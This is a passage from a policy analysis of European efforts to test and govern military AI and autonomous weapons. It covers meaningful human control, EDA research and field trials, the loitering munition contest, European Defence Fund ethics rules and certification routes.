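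The United States has favoured more flexible language. Its political declaration on military AI refers to "appropriate care" and "context-informed judgments", as Project Ploughshares notes. This wording lets commanders adjust supervision to the weapon and the situation, but it also makes it harder to prove that they supervised too little.

The case against relying on advance decisions is that circumstances change. After the operator's video cut out, the carrier's crew could have climbed out to surrender, or a civilian car could have pulled up beside it. According to the annex, nobody could have aborted the attack. *Human Oversight in AI drive defence* (Scherrenburg, 2025) argues that a person must weigh civilian safety, international rules and the mission, because these are moral judgements that go beyond data. A rule written before launch can anticipate some such changes, but the drone still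 has to recognise them.

Campaigners and humanitarian organisations want governments to settle the matter by treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) called on states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". Many governments also want binding rules. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count from midway through the November 2026 arms conference in Geneva.

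The conference did not produce a ban, and Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding one. States had earlier endorsed the principle that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. But Amoroso and Tamburrini point out in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems* that the consensus goes no further, and that even supporters of meaningful human control disagree about what it requires.

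The white paper's exception is too broad to help much with this disagreement. Time is short in most combat, and an enemy with a jammer can make human intervention impractical at any time. The exception would therefore cover both the drone in the story and a ship shooting down a missile, although only the drone is attacking a vehicle full of people. A ministry could write a narrower exception that allows automatic fire only at incoming missiles and unmanned drones. An operator would have to choose every other target, and the weapon would be forbidden to pick a new one if it lost contact.

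## How do these ideas reach projects, EU money and defence ministries?

The white paper's recommendations matter in practice only if someone with money or authority adopts them. A group of countries could write them into a joint project, the European Commission could make them a condition of EU funding, or a ministry could include them in its own contracts.

### CapTechs and joint research

The agency prepares its longer-term research in 15 groups called CapTechs, which cover fields such as ground systems, missiles, radar and simulation. Each group brings together national experts, companies, universities and research organisations under a moderator appointed by the agency. Members discuss possible projects, and interested governments negotiate the content and cost.

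A project on automatic air-to-air refuelling shows how this can develop. The European Defence Agency's CapTech for aerial systems completed the project's first phase in 2025, with flight tests in Spain and Germany, according to the agency's annual report. The Steering Board then approved a second phase on fully autonomous refuelling. In October 2026 the agency announced that Spain, Germany and Belgium were joining it to test refuelling drones in mid-air.

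Countries can also look for partners online. In 2025 the agency set up a matchmaking platform, where 340 users published more than 400 projects in five months.

At the end of 2025, the 52 running and 82 planned research projects were worth €788 million in total. The planned projects account for €490 million of this, and some of them may change or fall through. The total covers every kind of technology, including ceramic armour, quantum sensors and zero-emission buildings. One materials programme alone is worth €63 million.

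The annual report identifies only a few items as work on AI:

- a study of AI in missiles and munitions, which was under way
- a study of AI in air combat, also under way
- a study of generative AI for defence, which the agency had yet to launch
- a project to prototype a stealth drone with the help of AI, launched in 2025
- a study of AI for forecasting the weather on Earth and in space.

Several other projects probably depend on AI, although their titles don't mention it. They include work on swarms of underwater vehicles, protecting autonomous systems against enemy interference, and detecting camouflage. Camouflage detection would be useful to the air force with the hidden missile batteries.

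The annual report gives no separate value for the AI projects, so their share of the €788 million cannot be calculated. It also does not mention whether any of them use the white paper's properties or metrics. Four of the five are studies, which can recommend a test but may not produce a system to try it on. The study of generative AI could still be valuable, because the white paper calls for a framework to evaluate such models but does not supply the tests.

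### The Action Plan on Autonomous Systems

The European Defence Agency has a more detailed plan for autonomous systems than any it has published for AI in general. *The EDA Action Plan on Autonomous Systems* (2024) was approved in January 2024, nine months before the white paper's working group finished its first draft, so it cannot be a response to the white paper. It does deal with many of the same problems.

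It runs until 2038 and has three strands of work, which proceed in parallel:

- improving individual unmanned vehicles and the way people work with them
- getting semi-autonomous vehicles to cooperate with each other
- combining crewed vehicles with larger swarms that are close to fully autonomous, "excluding lethal autonomous weapons".

The exclusion is narrow. It appears only in the description of the last strand, and the published plan does not define a lethal autonomous weapon. One of the plan's three main applications is "joint fires", in which crewed and unmanned vehicles attack targets together, and the capabilities it is meant to support include armed drones and loitering munitions. Presumably these are acceptable if a person decides on the attack, but that depends on what counts as human control, which is disputed.

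According to the plan, traditional testing methods try to cover every scenario, which becomes unfeasible once a system can adapt to what it encounters. The plan calls for new test methods, simulations, test ranges and a database for training AI models. It also notes that countries' differing criteria make it hard to get one system approved in several of them.

The plan suggests certifying systems according to risk, which would let a ministry demand less evidence for a supply robot than for an armed one. It also suggests using AI to automate certification, which is a weaker idea because it is a little circular. An authority would first have to establish that it could trust the AI doing the certifying.

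The most useful proposal is a shared EU platform where countries could test autonomous systems with common scenarios, tools and measures of effectiveness. If Portugal and Poland tested the same drone there, each could use the other's results. But the plan commits the agency only to preparing a business case. Member states would then decide whether to create the platform.

The plan also created a community of experts, which has grown to more than 1,200 members. At the community's November 2025 meeting in Tallinn, participants discussed trustworthy AI and the need for secure, high-quality data, standard training methods and robust testing. Trustworthy AI appears in the annual report's chapter on research and innovation only in the description of this meeting.

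### HEDI's trials of AI decision support

HEDI, which ministers approved in May 2022, works on a shorter timescale than the CapTechs. It looks for promising technology, pays for proofs of concept and lets soldiers try the results.

In 2024 the European Defence Agency ran a project on AI in wargaming, in which officers practise making decisions in a simulated conflict. In 2025 it tested AI decision support for air and missile defence with prospective users. The agency expects this work to inform later experiments, but its annual report contains no findings from either project and no mention of a measure of trustworthiness.

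A trial of decision support needs to test the people as well as the software. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system recommends the right response to 95% of incoming missiles. If the officers using it catch only one in ten of its mistakes, the wrong response still goes ahead 4.5% of the time, compared with 5% without their check. Testers could measure this by inserting some bad recommendations and counting how many the officers reject. This would also show whether the officers had enough time and information to intervene, which is one of the white paper's human-factors requirements.

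### The 2025 logistics campaign

HEDI's first large field trial, held near Rome in the summer of 2025, tested delivering supplies by drone and ground robot. The European Defence Agency's *Autonomous Systems for Cross-Domain Logistics* (2025) reports that six companies brought 18 vehicles, which carried out 333 missions in five weeks. The campaign cost €1.2 million.

The trials became harder in stages. Vehicles first worked alone, then in groups on land or in the air, and finally in mixed groups of drones and ground robots. The organisers also simulated a contested environment, with conditions ranging from environmental interference to medium and high levels of active interference. This was sensible, since a robot that works well on a quiet test range may fail when someone jams its signal.

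The agency's documents give different figures for how many people took part. The annual report lists 108 experts from 22 countries, while the campaign briefing lists 150 field participants and 17 countries. The European Defence Agency's *HEDI 2.0* (2026), a booklet about the hub, lists 76 specialists from 16 countries. The figures may cover different groups, but the agency could have explained this.

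The briefing says the vehicles "demonstrated robust safety" and promising technical maturity. It does not explain how testers judged safety, how often a vehicle failed or how often an operator had to take over. It also does not mention the white paper, which had come out a few weeks earlier.

The number of missions also limits what the campaign could prove. The 18 vehicles included eight models, so each model would have completed about 42 missions if the organisers had divided the missions evenly. Even if a model never failed, this would show, at the usual 95% confidence level, only that it fails on fewer than about 7% of such missions. That limit may be good enough for carrying rations but not for carrying wounded soldiers.

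The campaign's main result is the Rapid Adoption Blueprint, a practical guide to adopting logistics robots quickly that sets out the conditions for testing and buying them. According to the briefing, countries' different rules restrict access to test areas. The briefing calls for "minimum viable safety and regulatory requirements" to speed up trials.

That is reasonable for an experiment on a closed range, where the organisers can keep people out of the way. It would be a poor standard for equipment an army intends to use among its own troops. The guide covers both testing and adoption, so it will need to distinguish between these cases.

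armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement office, drew attention to another gap: in many cases armed forces have no doctrine or procedures for ground robots yet. This makes validation difficult, since testers cannot check whether a robot suits its intended use until someone has decided what that use is. Field trials can help here, because soldiers may discover what a robot is good for by trying it.

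### The 2026 campaigns

The campaign that began in Portugal in September 2026 had higher stakes because it included weapons. Defence Online's *Portugal to host OPEX* (2026) reported that Portugal was turning the campaign's site, the Santa Margarida training area, into a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test new technology in a controlled setting. Euronews' *Au Portugal, l’Europe teste ses innovations militaires* (2026) described drones and electronic warfare as central to ARTEX26, the three-week exercise in Portugal.

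The campaign included a contest for loitering munitions, which are attack drones that search for a target before striking. More than 140 organisations expressed interest, according to the European Defence Agency's *EDA names five finalists for loitering munition challenge* (2026). The agency judged the written proposals on criteria such as technical maturity, operational relevance and safety. It then invited Helsing, Destinus, C-Astral, UAVision and Spirit Aeronautical Systems to compete in the field for €1.8 million in prizes.

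Military users were to test all five weapons in the same scenarios, assessing their resilience and their performance over the full mission. This would give ministries comparable data, which is much of what the white paper recommends. However, the published description does not mention how often a weapon picks the wrong target, or whether an operator can call off an attack. These are the most important things to measure for a weapon that searches for its own targets.

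The agency expects to announce the winners in 2027. It stresses that the contest is not a procurement and that the finalists' weapons are not necessarily ready to buy. But in September 2025 it had already secured agreement on a business case that lets 16 countries start buying loitering munitions together, so some of them could place orders before the results are out.

Parallel trials in Portugal involve the winners of BraveTech EU, a programme that supports defence innovation in Europe and Ukraine. Defence Industry Europe's *European Commission and European Defence Agency launch €35 million BraveTech EU phase* reports that the Commission has assigned the second phase to the agency, which will test the technology in scenarios drawn from the war in Ukraine. The phase's €35 million equals almost half of the agency's 2027 budget.

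At the award ceremony in Kyiv, Denk said that innovation must be "tested, trusted and rapidly turned into military capability", according to the European Defence Agency. Those steps are in the right order, but soldiers can trust a drone just because it worked in one test. The white paper calls for evidence that it will work under stated conditions.

The agency planned a smaller campaign for November at Bure in Switzerland. The European Defence Agency's *Switzerland to host EU OPEX campaign* (2026) lists three tasks for drones and ground robots in a town: delivering supplies, evacuating the injured and scouting. The Swiss placed the trials inside a large military exercise so the machines would have to work around real troops. The stated objectives include demonstrations, military feedback and the exchange of good practice, but no threshold for reliability.

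Testing for trustworthiness in these campaigns would not require many more missions. The organisers already have the vehicles, soldiers and jammers. They could choose five or six of the white paper's properties before each campaign, record every error and human intervention, and publish at least a summary. Ministries could confidentially share the details that might help an enemy.

### The European Defence Fund and its ethics rules

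The EDF offers much more money than the agency does, with almost €1 billion for the most recent cycle of projects. The Commission runs the fund but has entrusted the agency with managing 42 projects, worth more than €300 million. Most of these are medium-sized innovation projects led by smaller companies or research organisations.

Managing a project does not give the agency power over the fund's rules, which the EU set in Regulation (EU) 2021/697. That regulation makes the agency an observer on the committee of national representatives that oversees the fund's work programmes. The agency can argue there for including the white paper's methods in the programmes, but it cannot vote.

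The regulation, unlike the white paper, binds anyone who applies for the money. Applicants must assess the ethical issues in their own proposals. The Commission then screens the proposals with the help of independent experts and assesses more fully any that raise serious concerns. It can write conditions into the funding agreement and must reject any proposal that is ethically unacceptable.

This process takes place before funding is awarded, so it can stop a bad idea early. It is less suited to finding flaws in a system, because applicants usually have not built one yet. A consortium might promise in good faith that operators will be able to override its drone, and learn only in field trials that operators do not have enough time to do so.

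The regulation, as adopted in 2021, also bars the fund from supporting the development of lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over decisions to select and engage targets when they carry out "strikes against humans". The fund may still support early-warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes.

Each part of this wording matters:

- The rule concerns only what the fund pays for. A country can develop the same weapon with its own money.
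- It requires the possibility of human control. A weapon with a manual mode might qualify even if soldiers normally left that mode off.
- It refers to strikes against humans. An interceptor that destroys missiles falls outside it, but the status of a drone that attacks a personnel carrier is less clear, because the target is a vehicle and the people are inside.
- It does not define meaningful human control, so the Commission and its experts have to interpret the phrase for each proposal.

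The second and third points could leave a large gap. The makers of the drone in the white paper's case study could argue that its operator had meaningful control when she confirmed the target, and that the drone was attacking a vehicle rather than humans. The Commission could close much of this gap by stating that a strike on an occupied vehicle counts as a strike on humans, and that operators must be able to exercise control in the conditions where they will use the weapon.

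EU-funded projects can also develop their own methods. AI4DEF, a project under the fund's predecessor, adapted the EU's checklist for trustworthy AI to defence. Developers use the civilian version, from 2020, to assess their own systems under the seven requirements that the white paper later endorsed. Such a checklist takes few resources and can reveal a problem that engineers overlooked. But because developers are judging their own work, a ministry would still need independent tests.

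### Adoption by defence ministries

A ministry could adopt the white paper's approach without waiting for the EU. It could ask bidders to link each risk to a property and a metric, or require its test centre to repeat the supplier's measurements. The chapters on research, joint development and procurement in the European Defence Agency's annual report do not name a ministry that has done this. Ministries often keep test plans secret, so some may have used parts of the white paper without announcing it.

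The agency has done something similar for military aircraft. It promotes a set of European requirements for certifying and maintaining them, which member states and several other countries have widely adopted. The national airworthiness authorities, which sign the certificates, meet in a forum to keep the requirements up to date.

Most of the white paper's authors, by contrast, came from companies. It gives ministries a long list of properties to choose from instead of requirements that an authority could copy into its own rules. More authorities would probably adopt a short set of requirements for one type of system.

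In 2025 the same forum started work on airworthiness requirements for unmanned aircraft. The annual report does not mention AI in connection with this work, but more and more drones use it to navigate and recognise objects. The authorities could start by requiring suppliers to state each AI component's operational design domain and to show what the drone does when it leaves that domain.

Test centres are another route for these ideas. In 2025 the European Defence Agency and the EU Military Staff began carrying out a ten-year strategy for testing and evaluation, and in October 2026 the agency called for closer cooperation on testing. If a few centres agreed to measure the same properties in the same way, ministries could start comparing results even without common rules.

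### Speed, dependence and assurance

All of this takes time, and many people in European defence believe time is short. Federica Valente, who coordinates research and innovation at the agency, argues that technological superiority increasingly depends on how fast armed forces experiment, learn and adopt new equipment. According to the annual report, the US spends about 16% of its defence budget on research, development and testing, compared with about 4% in the EU.

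The war in Ukraine is the main evidence for this view. At the first campaign in Italy, the European Defence Agency said the war had cut development times from years to weeks. A drone that passes every test may be obsolete by the time it reaches the front. Delay can also kill people, for instance when soldiers have to carry supplies along a road that a robot could have used.

But Ukraine's speed depends on constant feedback. When a drone fails, its users find out at once and can tell the manufacturer what went wrong. An army at peace doesn't get this feedback, so if it buys quickly and tests little, it may discover the faults only when a war begins. Software makes this worse because every copy has the same weakness, so an enemy who finds one way to fool a drone can use it against the whole fleet.

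The airworthiness authorities keep their normal requirements but have written common guidelines for departing from them in a crisis. Ministries could do the same for AI by deciding in advance which tests a commander may skip in an emergency, who must approve this and when the system has to go back for full testing. This would be safer than improvising during a war, and it would leave the peacetime standard intact.

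Dependence on American AI models adds to the pressure, because a US company or the US government could restrict a model that a European headquarters relies on. The annual report calls strategic autonomy "a long-term necessity", though it does not discuss American models specifically. Testing is also harder when a ministry uses a model on the supplier's servers, because the supplier may update the model and the ministry's test results would then describe a version no longer in use.

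A European model would reduce the political risk, but it would not necessarily be more reliable. It could still invent information or fail on unfamiliar images, and if it were less capable it might make more mistakes. A rush to replace American models could also leave less time for testing. Ministries should put European and American models through the same tests. Whatever the supplier's nationality, they should insist on a fixed version that runs on computers they control, so they can decide when to change it.

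The amount of evidence required should depend mostly on what happens if the system fails. An army can reasonably send supply robots to a few units after a short trial and improve them as soldiers report problems. A loitering munition should go through a slower process because its mistakes can kill people.
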